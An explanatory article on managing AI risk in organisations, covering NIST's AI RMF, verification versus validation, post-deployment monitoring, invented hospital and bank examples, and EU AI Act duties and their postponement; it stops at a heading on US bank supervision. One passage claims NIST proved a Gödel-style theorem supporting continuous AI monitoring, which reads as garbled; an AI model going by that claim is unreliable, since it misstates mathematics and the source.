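# Socio-technical risk management for AI systems: verification, monitoring, controls and the difference between confidence and evidence

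## What AI risk management is, and what "socio-technical" means

AI risk management is the work of finding out what harm an AI system could do, judging how likely and serious that harm is, and acting to reduce it. Companies that build AI systems do this work, and so do the hospitals, banks and public offices that use them. They test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and limit what it can do. People in the field disagree about who should do this work, how strict it should be, and how well the results predict the harm a system will cause.

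Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a program that scores loan applicants and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

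On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) where they used to write AI. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that SI has the meaning federal law already gave to AI, and that existing statutes, regulations and contracts are unchanged. The new name therefore does not imply abilities beyond human ones, as "superintelligence" usually does in the AI industry. The definition could change, since the President gave the White House science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory one, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* Usage is mixed for now. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on "SI incidents", while Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand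 causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on agency websites in December.

### Risk, hazard and control

Suppose a public benefits office puts a chatbot on its website to advise people on their claims. (The office and its figures are invented.) The chatbot holds 200,000 conversations a year. In 1 of every 100 conversations, it gives the wrong opening hours, and a claimant wastes $5 on a trip. In 1 of every 2,000, it gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, and a claimant loses $3,000.

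NIST defines risk as a combined measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

- Opening hours: 200,000 × 1/100 × $5 = $10,000 a year
- Deadlines: 200,000 × 1/2,000 × $3,000 = $300,000 a year

The rarer mistake carries thirty times the risk. But multiplying likelihood by harm treats 100 people who each lose $3,000 as equal to 60,000 people who each waste a trip, and many would not accept that. NIST calls risk only "a function of" likelihood and harm, which leaves room to give grave harms extra weight, and it wants the most urgent attention to go to risks of death or serious injury. An office seldom knows either the likelihood or the harm well, and NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low.

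ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be good or bad. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reprints this definition in its glossary, under *Risk*. What counts as a risk then depends on whose objectives are used. If the benefits office cares only about shorter queues, a claimant's loss of $3,000 hardly counts as a risk to its objectives. On NIST's account, harm to individuals and communities counts directly.

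Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear to reach its aims. NIST does not prescribe a level. One benefits office might accept the wasted trips but refuse to release a chatbot that ever gets a deadline wrong, while an office with fewer staff might accept both. But the people who set the tolerance are often not the people who bear the risk. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the same NIST framework, notes that residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has taken its precautions, falls directly on users and affected communities. It also says that where severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, development and use should cease until the organisation can manage the risk. This rule sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on what the organisation regards as severe.

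Safety engineers distinguish a harm from the condition that makes it possible. Thomas (2013), teaching an analysis method based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, defined a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. If a chatbot has last year's deadlines stored in it, that is a hazard, and the accident happens when a claimant who is nearly out of time believes one of them. An office's accident count stays at zero until the first accident, but the office can look for hazards before anyone has lost money.

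A control is a measure that prevents a harm, detects it or limits its effects. The office could make the chatbot link to the official list of deadlines instead of stating them. It could have a caseworker read a sample of conversations each week, or promise to accept late appeals from anyone whom the chatbot misled. ISO 31000's definition, which ERA's *Control* reprints, includes a caution that a control may not have the intended or assumed effect. Writing down a control therefore doesn't show that it lowers the risk.

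### Verification, validation and monitoring

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the written list of what it must do. Validation means checking that the system does what its users and those affected need in the setting of use. ISO 9000, the international quality standard from which NIST takes its glossary wording, requires "objective evidence" for both. One glossary entry, NIST's *validation*, also defines validation more plainly, as measuring whether a system meets people's "true needs and expectations". In systems engineers' shorthand, verification shows that "the system was built right" (SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*) and validation shows that "the right system was built" (SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*). SEBoK is an online reference work for the profession.

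The benefits chatbot shows how the two can differ. Suppose the specification requires correct answers to at least 98% of 1,000 test questions, with each reply arriving within three seconds. The chatbot answers 985 correctly and takes two seconds per reply, so it passes verification.

The office then invites 50 claimants to ask about their own cases. One types that her partner has moved in and asks whether her payment will change. The chatbot correctly gives her the general rule. She hasn't mentioned that her partner works part time, because she doesn't know it matters, so she leaves with the wrong idea of what she will receive. Fourteen of the 50 leave with a misunderstanding like hers. The chatbot still meets its specification, because every answer was correct for the question the claimant typed, but it has failed validation. The test questions had not revealed this problem because the people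 who wrote them knew the rules and included all the relevant facts.

Conversely, a chatbot that took five seconds to reply would fail verification, but claimants might not mind.

The office changes the chatbot so that it first asks about household and earnings, repeats the trial with better results, and opens the service to the public. In April the legislature raises the earnings limit and nobody updates the chatbot. The earlier checks were sound when they were done, but they could not have caught an error that did not yet exist. Monitoring, which means measuring a system's behaviour and effects after people start using it, can catch such errors. Here, a caseworker might compare 50 of the chatbot's answers each week with the rules in force. Engineers use the term "drift" for changes like the new earnings limit, where the inputs, the behaviour or the setting shifts and old test results stop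 being reliable.

Even as verification, the 98.5% score is also flawed, because it counts a wrong opening hour and a wrong deadline as one mistake each, although the wrong deadline costs 600 times as much. NIST asks those who measure accuracy to use test sets that represent expected conditions of use, and to take into account that some failures do more harm than others.

NIST calls all this checking TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) and recommends repeating it throughout a system's life. Outside the standards, people use these words more loosely. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on how to evaluate AI, gives two sample questions for "verification and validation": whether a system makes videos to the user's specification, and whether it classifies material as the vendor claims. Both are closer to verification in the ISO sense. The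 paper puts a question much closer to validation, whether automatic summaries are of value to users, under "testing and evaluation". It is therefore worth asking a company that says it has validated a product what it validated the product against, and with whom.

### The socio-technical view

The idea of a socio-technical system comes from coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth published the institute's study of the longwall method, in which miners used machinery to work a single long coal face. Miners had previously worked in small groups that organised themselves, and mechanisation broke those groups up. Psych Safety's short guide to the study, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, gives the central finding that both safety and output had depended on the groups. Trist and Bamforth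 concluded that machinery and the organisation of work need to be designed together.

Schwartz and colleagues credit the two men with coining the term. Trist later made a slightly narrower claim when he, Higgin and colleagues reported on further research in the pits of north-west Durham. They wrote that the 1951 study was the origin of their approach, which treats each production unit as a socio-technical system. In the Durham research they compared conventional crews with "composite" ones, whose members all had several skills, could exchange shifts and shared their pay equally. The way the men worked together had been chosen rather than dictated by the machinery.

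Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues brought the idea to bear on machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Their subject was the attempt to make algorithms fair, and they described five "traps" for researchers who leave out the social setting. The benefits office could fall into every one of them:

- **Framing:** it tests the chatbot's answers and ignores what claimants do with them.
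- **Portability:** it buys a chatbot that worked well for tax enquiries and assumes that it will work for benefits.
- **Formalism:** it reduces fair treatment to one formula, when claimants and officials disagree about what fairness requires.
- **Ripple effects:** it overlooks how the chatbot changes the office around it, for instance when experienced advisers leave because only the angriest callers still reach them.
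- **Solutionism:** it never considers that a simpler claim form might have helped more than any chatbot.

By 2023 the term "socio-technical" had entered official guidance. NIST describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature" and says risk can come from how people use a system, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with and its social context.

This is why one model can be safe in one workplace and harmful in another. In the example of the 100 wrong deadlines a year, suppose that caseworkers, rather than claimants, use the chatbot and look up each deadline before passing it on. If they catch nine errors in ten, the expected loss falls from $300,000 to $30,000. Then a manager doubles the number of cases each caseworker must close in a day, and they stop looking up the deadlines. The expected loss returns to $300,000. The model hasn't changed, so a test of the model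 alone would have given the same score throughout.

The developer is often badly placed to foresee any of this. NIST observes that organisations that build AI systems often lack information about how others may use them, and that those who deploy a system may not realise that their use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind. A system's technical sophistication is also a poor guide to its risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, suggests in a framework for its examiners that a simple rule-based program with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

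The socio-technical view counts quotas, pay and legislation as part of the system, which makes it hard to say where the system ends or what a tester should test. Schwartz and colleagues, who want more evaluation of this kind, concede that machine learning practitioners struggle to know which facts about the setting to include, and when. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, avoid the problem by leaving the setting out. They work at scale and let a buyer compare two models on the same tasks. But they measure only immediate output, such as whether an answer is accurate, and Schwartz and colleagues argue that finding out what happens when people act on the output requires studying people as they use it. A good benchmark score is real evidence about a model, but much weaker evidence about a benefits office that uses it.

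### Three things called confidence

People who discuss AI risk use "confidence" to mean a model's stated certainty, a user's trust, or an organisation's belief that its product is safe, but evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

A model's stated certainty, whether a phrase or a figure such as "90% sure", is part of its output. A tester can check the figure by collecting many answers given with that same figure and counting how many are correct. If about 90 in every 100 are correct, the model is well calibrated at that level, at least for the kind of question tested. One correct answer shows almost nothing about calibration, and a model's statement that it is usually reliable is also output that needs checking.

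Users show their trust in an AI system by what they do with its answers. NIST cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and that they often see such systems as more objective than humans, rightly or not. The benefits office could use a satisfaction survey to measure how much users trust the system. To learn whether that trust is well placed, it could run a trial with made-up claims, mix wrong answers in with correct ones, and see whether people follow the correct ones and question the rest. Trust can also grow without any gain in accuracy. NIST writes that transparency increases confidence in an AI system, but also that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate.

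An organisation's belief that its product is safe is a judgement by managers and engineers, who may have a financial and reputational stake in it. Engineering language can make this belief sound like a finding. One definition of validation in SEBoK includes "gaining confidence" that a system can do its job in the intended environment, but that confidence is only as reliable as the activities that produced it. For the benefits office, the evidence would be the test scores, the trial with claimants, the weekly comparisons with the rules in force, and records of whether the controls worked when needed. OCC uses "assurance" in roughly this sense, to mean evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. These checks are informative because they could have revealed a problem. A lack of complaints is a poor substitute, since a claimant who missed her deadline may well blame herself and never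 learn that the chatbot was wrong.

A model can be well calibrated while its users and managers are both mistaken about how far to trust it. Suppose the chatbot assigns 60% confidence to some of the deadlines it gives, and 60% of those deadlines are correct. The designers leave the figure off the screen to keep the page simple, so claimants treat the dates as certain. The managers see heavy use and few complaints, and conclude that the service is safe.

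## The view that risk management is a continuing process inside organisations

If neither a model's stated certainty nor a manager's good impression can show that a service is safe, somebody has to check. NIST and the international standards bodies give this job to the organisations that build and use AI systems. In their view, guidance should describe the results of good risk management, such as a tested system and a named person who can switch it off, and let each organisation choose how to achieve them. The organisation should repeat this work for as long as it uses the system.

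### The case for outcomes and repetition

The first argument for this view is that the harm a system does depends on who uses it and for what. Nobody can list all the harms in advance, but a hospital or a bank at least knows its own staff and customers. Tests that suit a tool for reading X-rays would be wasteful for one that predicts how many clean sheets a ward will need. NIST therefore aimed for "a catalog of outcomes and approaches" rather than prescribing the same methods to everyone. It also warns that trying to eliminate every risk can lead organisations to spend time and money on trivial risks, leaving less for serious ones.

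NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. If it had prescribed particular tests in January 2023, organisations might still be running them on systems the tests' designers had not anticipated. Leaving the methods open lets testers improve them, but also lets careless organisations choose weak ones.

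Risk management has to be repeated because AI systems and their settings change. NIST lists ways in which AI differs from ordinary software, including training data that goes out of date, large pre-trained models whose failures are hard to predict, and drift that may call for more frequent maintenance. A single approval before release would soon lose its value. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof in support of a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to AI security. The proof extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It concerns security, while the AI RMF applies continual checking to every kind of risk.

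NIST calls AI systems socio-technical for reasons beyond the influence of users and settings. Designers have to leave some things out when they turn a human situation into numbers, and they may leave out something that mattered. NIST also notes that in some perceptual tasks, the AI can amplify a person's bias until their joint decision is more biased than either would have made alone. Finally, different teams often choose a system's purpose, build the model and put it to use, so a later team's decision can undo an earlier team's good intentions.

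NIST warns that people may assume AI works well in all settings, so an organisation can't rely on its staff to notice when a tool has reached its limits. It has to find those limits itself and tell staff what they are.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities. Map describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers decisions about the risks that the other work has revealed. The four functions contain 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two describing how things stand when an organisation has done the work properly. These four bear most directly on testing and control:

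| Outcome | Subcategory | NIST's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Measure 2.5 | Before release, the organisation has shown the system to be "valid and reliable" |
| Monitoring in use | Measure 2.4 | The system's functionality and behaviour "are monitored when in production" |
| Separating checkers from builders | Measure 1.3 | Assessments involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" and/or independent assessors |
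| Switching a system off | Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms and responsibilities exist "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that do not perform as intended |

None of these sentences specifies a pass mark or a test. Under Measure 2.3, the organisation should also demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of use, but the organisation decides what counts as similar. NIST says the actions are not a checklist, and organisations may select the subcategories that suit their resources. It expects most of them to start with Map after setting up Govern, but allows any order.

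An example with an invented hospital and figures can show how the functions fit together. The hospital discharges 300 patients a week, and its nurses have time to phone 60 of them to ask how they are recovering. The nurses currently decide whom to call. The hospital is considering a tool that ranks patients by their risk of returning as an emergency within 30 days, so that the nurses can call the 60 ranked highest.

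Under Govern, the hospital first makes the medical director responsible for the decision to use the tool. It also adds the tool to its inventory of AI systems and plans what nurses will do if the supplier's service fails. Because the data team will install the tool, a statistician from another department will check it, and the hospital gives the statistician the power to block its release. Measure 1.3 does not provide that power, and its "and/or" allows the hospital to use its own employee, who may be reluctant to disappoint the medical director. The hospital records these arrangements in a short policy that names the people involved.

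NIST would ideally separate the roles further, so that the people who verify and validate a system are not the ones who test and evaluate it. A small hospital may not have enough qualified staff for that, and NIST recognises that smaller organisations may face different challenges from large ones.

Map produces a description of the tool's setting, a risk tolerance and a decision on whether to go ahead. The supplier's documents show that the ranking depends heavily on earlier admissions, and a nurse points out that someone who has just become seriously ill for the first time could rank low. The hospital chooses the nurses' old call lists as a comparison for the tool. NIST calls this a human baseline and warns that it is hard to construct, because AI systems do tasks differently from people. The hospital then sets its tolerance: the tool must miss no more patients than the nurses did, both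 overall and among patients with no admission in the previous two years. The medical director approves a test on old records but does not yet allow the tool to affect anyone's care.

For Measure, the statistician runs the tool on the records of 2,000 patients from the previous year, 200 of whom came back as emergencies. The nurses had phoned one patient in five, so she counts how many of the 200 appear in the top fifth of the tool's ranking.

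| Patients who came back | Number | In the tool's top fifth | On the nurses' lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier admission within two years | 160 | 134 (84%) | 106 (66%) |
| No earlier admission within two years | 40 | 16 (40%) | 24 (60%) |
| All | 200 | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) |

The tool finds 20 more patients than the nurses did, but it does worse with newly ill patients and so falls outside the hospital's tolerance. The overall score would not have shown this. NIST suggests that accuracy measurements include separate results for different parts of the data.

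The comparison is also slightly unfair to the nurses. If a phone call kept a patient out of hospital, that patient is not among the 200, so the records omit some of the nurses' successes. Under Measure 2.13, organisations should evaluate their tests as well as their systems, and doing so should reveal this flaw. The statistician describes the flaw in her test report, next to the results.

NIST lists under Manage four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The hospital could avoid the risk by not buying the tool, but it decides to mitigate the risk instead. Nurses will call the tool's top 45 patients and choose the other 15 themselves from the newly ill. In a second test, nurses choose from old records without knowing what happened next, and the combination meets the tolerance. The medical director signs the approval, with a note of how many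 patients the hospital still expects to miss.

The approval comes with a monitoring plan. Every Monday a nurse counts the patients who came back as emergencies without having received a call. The hospital expects about seven a week. If the count reaches 12 two weeks in a row (one high count could be chance), the senior nurse on duty switches the ranking off and the nurses go back to making their own lists.

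In October the count rises to 13 and then to 15, and the senior nurse switches the ranking off. The hospital learns that a data company it had never heard of, which prepares patient records for the supplier, has changed its codes for heart failure. The tool does not recognise the new codes, so it has been ranking patients with heart failure too low. The hospital returns to Map to find out who else contributes to the tool.

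The process found the fault, but only after patients had been harmed, because the weekly count covers just those who have already come back as emergencies. The unrecognised codes were a hazard from the day they arrived, and a weekly count of patients with a heart failure code could have revealed them sooner. The subcategory on monitoring does not specify which of these two groups a hospital should count.

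### The Generative AI Profile and the ISO standards

Organisations can write a profile that applies the framework's functions to a particular sector, technology or use. An employer might write one for hiring. An organisation can also use a profile to compare how it manages AI risk now with how it wants to, and so identify the gaps.

NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Dhiman (2026) reports in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the profile identifies 12 areas of risk that generative AI creates or worsens, and proposes more than 200 actions, each linked to one of the four functions. One of the 12 areas is "confabulation", NIST's name for false content that a model presents with confidence.

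The hospital would need this profile if its supplier added a language model that wrote a summary of each patient for the nurse to read before calling. A ranking tool can only put patients in the wrong order, but a summary can include a test result that no laboratory produced, and the statistician's test on 2,000 records would not detect this. The profile lists new things for her to look for, but it is voluntary and leaves the hospital to set its own risk tolerance.

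The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) take much the same view in their joint standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records through which an organisation controls its work with AI. It uses the "Plan-Do-Check-Act" cycle of older ISO standards, in which an organisation plans its work, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The standard requires a risk assessment, and also an impact assessment for systems that could greatly affect individuals, groups or society.

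An accredited body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, but not that it meets the AI RMF. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit each year, so an outside auditor may notice that routine monitoring, such as a weekly count, has stopped.

But Dhiman, who compared the documents and did not study their effects, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. In principle, the hospital could hold a certificate and still use a tool that misses 60% of newly ill patients, provided it had assessed and accepted that risk.

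ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It is guidance and offers no certificate, so it is closer in purpose to the AI RMF. Because ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of objectives, a hospital that uses it has to make sure that its patients' recovery is one of its objectives.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces draft guidance on managing technology risks, including those of AI, as part of an organisation's whole portfolio of risks. Managers would express each risk in terms of money, mission or reputation, so a hospital's board could weigh a faulty ranking tool against a leaking roof. However, if the tool's fault means that nobody phones a patient, the hospital may lose neither money nor reputation. The harm to her will then count only if the board treats her recovery as part of the hospital's mission.

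### Who sets the tolerance

Under Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, a system's remaining risk should not exceed the risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance and can always choose one that the system meets. The hospital's tool failed because the tolerance covered newly ill patients separately. If the hospital had required only that the tool miss no more patients overall than the nurses did, the same tool would have passed on the same data, because it found 150 patients and the nurses found 130. With either tolerance, the hospital could truthfully say it had followed the framework.

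NIST replies that an acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the use, and changes as systems, policies and norms change. It says organisations should follow the limits already set by law or their profession, and define a "reasonable" tolerance where no such limits exist. But NIST doesn't say what is reasonable, and in a roadmap that accompanies the framework, it lists guidance on developing reasonable tolerances as work it still wants to do. It also concedes in the framework that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings while the difficulty of specifying tolerances remains unresolved.

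NIST is right that a single national figure would make little sense, because how many missed patients a hospital can tolerate depends partly on how many nurses it has to make calls. But NIST could have said more about when an organisation sets its tolerance and whom it consults, without naming a figure. Under Map 1.5, organisations determine and document their tolerances. Since they may carry out the functions in any order, however, the hospital could look at the statistician's table first and then write a tolerance that the tool already meets. Requiring organisations to set the tolerance before the test would prevent this, and asking patients what they would accept would include the people who bear the risk.

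The objection therefore refutes the claim that following the AI RMF proves a system is safe. It is a weaker objection to using the framework to organise the work. A hospital that has written down its risk tolerance has at least given its patients and any regulator something specific to dispute.

### Systems built from other companies' parts

The data company that changed the heart failure codes is part of what Sheh and Geappen (2025) call the supply chain, which includes everyone who contributes to a system's final output, such as those who collect its data or host its software. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, they object that the AI RMF deals mainly with one organisation using one system and mentions supply chains only in passing, under Govern.

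This is a little harsh as a description of the text, since Map 4 and Manage 3 also deal with suppliers, and Manage 3.2 specifically covers monitoring pre-trained models. But these subcategories leave the hospital to manage parts it may not be able to see. NIST itself says that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that its measures may not match those of the organisation using the system.

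Sheh and Geappen compare AI with processed food. A food manufacturer records the supplier and batch number of each ingredient, and its suppliers keep similar records. When someone finds a contaminated batch, the supplier can warn every manufacturer that used it. Comparable records for AI are still in development. Sheh and Geappen argue that AI needs them more than food does, because faults from different suppliers can combine in ways that are hard to work out from the final output.

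They also propose a simple way to list a system's suppliers. It divides the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and names the roles that people or companies can have in each. For data, the roles are creating or labelling it, defining collections of it, storing it and using it. If the hospital had asked its supplier who filled each role, it would probably have heard of the data company before October and could have asked for notice of any change to the codes. The list is meant for people without much expertise in AI and mainly shows them whom to ask. It doesn't require anyone to answer, and the hospital has a contract only with its supplier.

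Some AI is never recorded in an organisation's inventory. In one of Sheh and Geappen's examples, an update to a tablet that clinicians use for medical records adds an AI keyboard that predicts the next word. A clinician filling in a patient's record may not realise at first that the software is suggesting words. The hospital can't map or measure this system because nobody there decided to use it.

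NIST's plans now include work on supply chains. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile for critical infrastructure that would help operators tell their developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system, in terms those companies can act on. The profile would also promote "visibility and collaboration across the supply chain". The division of responsibility is still unsettled. In November 2026, after a workshop on AI incidents, NIST listed clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work.

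### The framework's current status

The current version of the framework is still 1.0, from 26 January 2023. NIST says on its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it is revising this version, but gives no publication date for a new one. NIST had already promised to review the framework, with formal input from the AI community, by 2028. It would number a version with minor changes 1.1 and a major revision 2.0.

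According to a note that accompanies NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) online, part of the revision follows from the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One of the six categories under Govern covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so the change will affect the list of outcomes as well as the introductory text. The three subjects do not include tests for fairness and bias, which come under Measure 2.11. The hospital's separate check on newly ill patients would make sense under either version, since it came from a nurse's observation about how the tool ranks people.

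The April 2026 concept note is a two-page announcement that NIST is starting work on the profile, which does not exist yet. Sheh and Stanley give examples of systems the profile might cover, including AI agents that respond to cyberattacks and tools that monitor industrial plants. They want it to address the demands of infrastructure, such as predictable behaviour, safe failure and compatibility with old equipment. They also ask operators to report where existing guidance is confusing or contradictory. Separately, NIST invited comments until 6 October 2026 on a draft framework for evaluating AI systems, called TEVV-Athlon.

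Several websites have nevertheless reported that NIST has published a version 2.0. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, for example, describes a draft dated 8 April 2026 with a profile for AI agents. NIST's page lists no such draft, only the concept note on infrastructure dated 7 April. There is a proposed profile for agents, but Dhiman attributes it to "community efforts" outside NIST. A supplier that claims to comply with "AI RMF 2.0" is therefore citing a document that NIST has not published.

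## The view that testing and monitoring must be required and supervised

The AI RMF is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect the companies that say they follow it. Many legislators and bank supervisors think this is too weak for systems that influence who gets a loan or a job. They want organisations to be required to test and monitor these systems, and to answer to an authority that can demand the results and act on them.

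### When a worthwhile test does not pay

In an invented example, a bank is about to use a program that scores small businesses applying for loans. Another month of testing would cost the bank $300,000, mostly in delayed business, and would have a one-in-four chance of finding a fault. If the fault exists and nobody finds it, the bank will refuse 800 sound businesses, costing each of them $5,000 and the bank $400,000 in lost interest.

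- Expected benefit of the test to applicants: 1/4 × 800 × $5,000 = $1,000,000
- Expected benefit to the bank: 1/4 × $400,000 = $100,000
- Cost to the bank: $300,000

The test is worth $1.1 million and costs $300,000, but the bank saves $200,000 by skipping it. A conscientious manager might order the test anyway, but one who has to meet a target by December might skip it, and the businesses would never learn why the bank refused them.

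Suppose a supervisor inspects one bank in four each year and always notices a missing test. Skipping the test then saves a bank money on average unless the fine exceeds $800,000. If the supervisor can inspect only one bank in 20, the fine has to exceed $4 million. The effect of a legal duty therefore depends on the number of inspectors and the size of the penalties as well as its wording.

Companies also neglect checks that would protect their own money. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how likely losses were to occur together under stress, and that nobody independent challenged those models enough. It adds that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit. These cases are good evidence that an organisation's own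 checkers can fail to challenge it, but weaker evidence for legal duties, because the law already required outside audits of Enron and WorldCom, and supervisors already inspected the banks.

### The EU AI Act's chain of duties

The European Union's 2024 AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. As Dhiman explains, these include AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and assessing creditworthiness. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. If the bank buys its scoring program from a software company, the software company is the provider and owes most of the duties.

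The requirements begin with risk management. In the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, *Article 9* requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both proper use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The provider must repeat this throughout the system's life. It should remove risks by changing the design where it can, then use controls, information and training to address those that remain.

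The provider must also test the system before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Unlike an organisation that follows the AI RMF, the software company would have to set a threshold beforehand, for instance that the program refuses no more than 5% of sound businesses. But the company would still choose that figure. The remaining risk must also be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges this.

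Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider must consider the training and setting it can expect, but it can do little if the bank later doubles each loan officer's workload.

*Article 14* deals with those loan officers. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides whether an officer has two minutes or 20 for each application. When a system is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical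 features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

Under *Article 15*, a system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act gives no figure, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, so the bank can compare it with its own results. Providers must also guard against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. If the scoring program wrongly refuses most bakeries, its new training data will include few bakeries that repaid, and retraining may reinforce the error.

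Once the system is on the market, *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The data should show whether the system still meets the earlier requirements, and the results go back into the risk management process under Article 9. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the purpose is for providers to learn from experience and correct faults in good time.

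Some of that experience is hard to collect. The software company depends largely on the bank to report which borrowers repaid. A business that the bank refused has no loan to repay, so 800 wrongful refusals could be missing from the repayment data. To find them, the company might ask the bank to lend to a small random sample of the businesses that the program would refuse, but this lending costs money and the bank would have to agree to it.

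The last duty brings in an outsider. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has established that the AI system probably caused it. The latest dates, counted from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, are:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- Two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

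The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a dangerous product off the market. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns across many systems. For example, an authority with reports from 30 banks could recognise a common fault where a single bank might see three odd refusals as bad luck.

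However, a bank that never looks for unlawful discrimination will not become aware of it, so the 15 days will never start. Companies may also disagree about what is serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis of the procedure, criticises the Act's threshold as vague. This matters because, under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system itself assesses whether the system complies before selling it, so authorities mostly have to rely on later inspections, complaints and reports.

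### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for postponing the requirements. Technical standards, which would tell companies how to meet requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy, were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising companies and assessing systems. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise says the postponement is meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect.

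Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the European Commission had also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had not yet chosen an enforcement body. The Act required final guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September.

This record is awkward for those who favour supervision. A company that wanted to comply could not always find out how, and in some countries it had no inspector to answer to. These problems arose more because public bodies were late than because anyone discovered that the duties were wrong. Raposo (2026), however, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the duties themselves are the problem. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real",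 and concludes that Brussels has only gained time.

The original Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission now only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027. If it takes until then, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to adapt their plans. The postponement also leaves those whom these systems assess, such as a business that a scoring program wrongly refuses, without the protection of these duties for 16 more months, though other laws on credit and discrimination still apply.

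### US bank supervision

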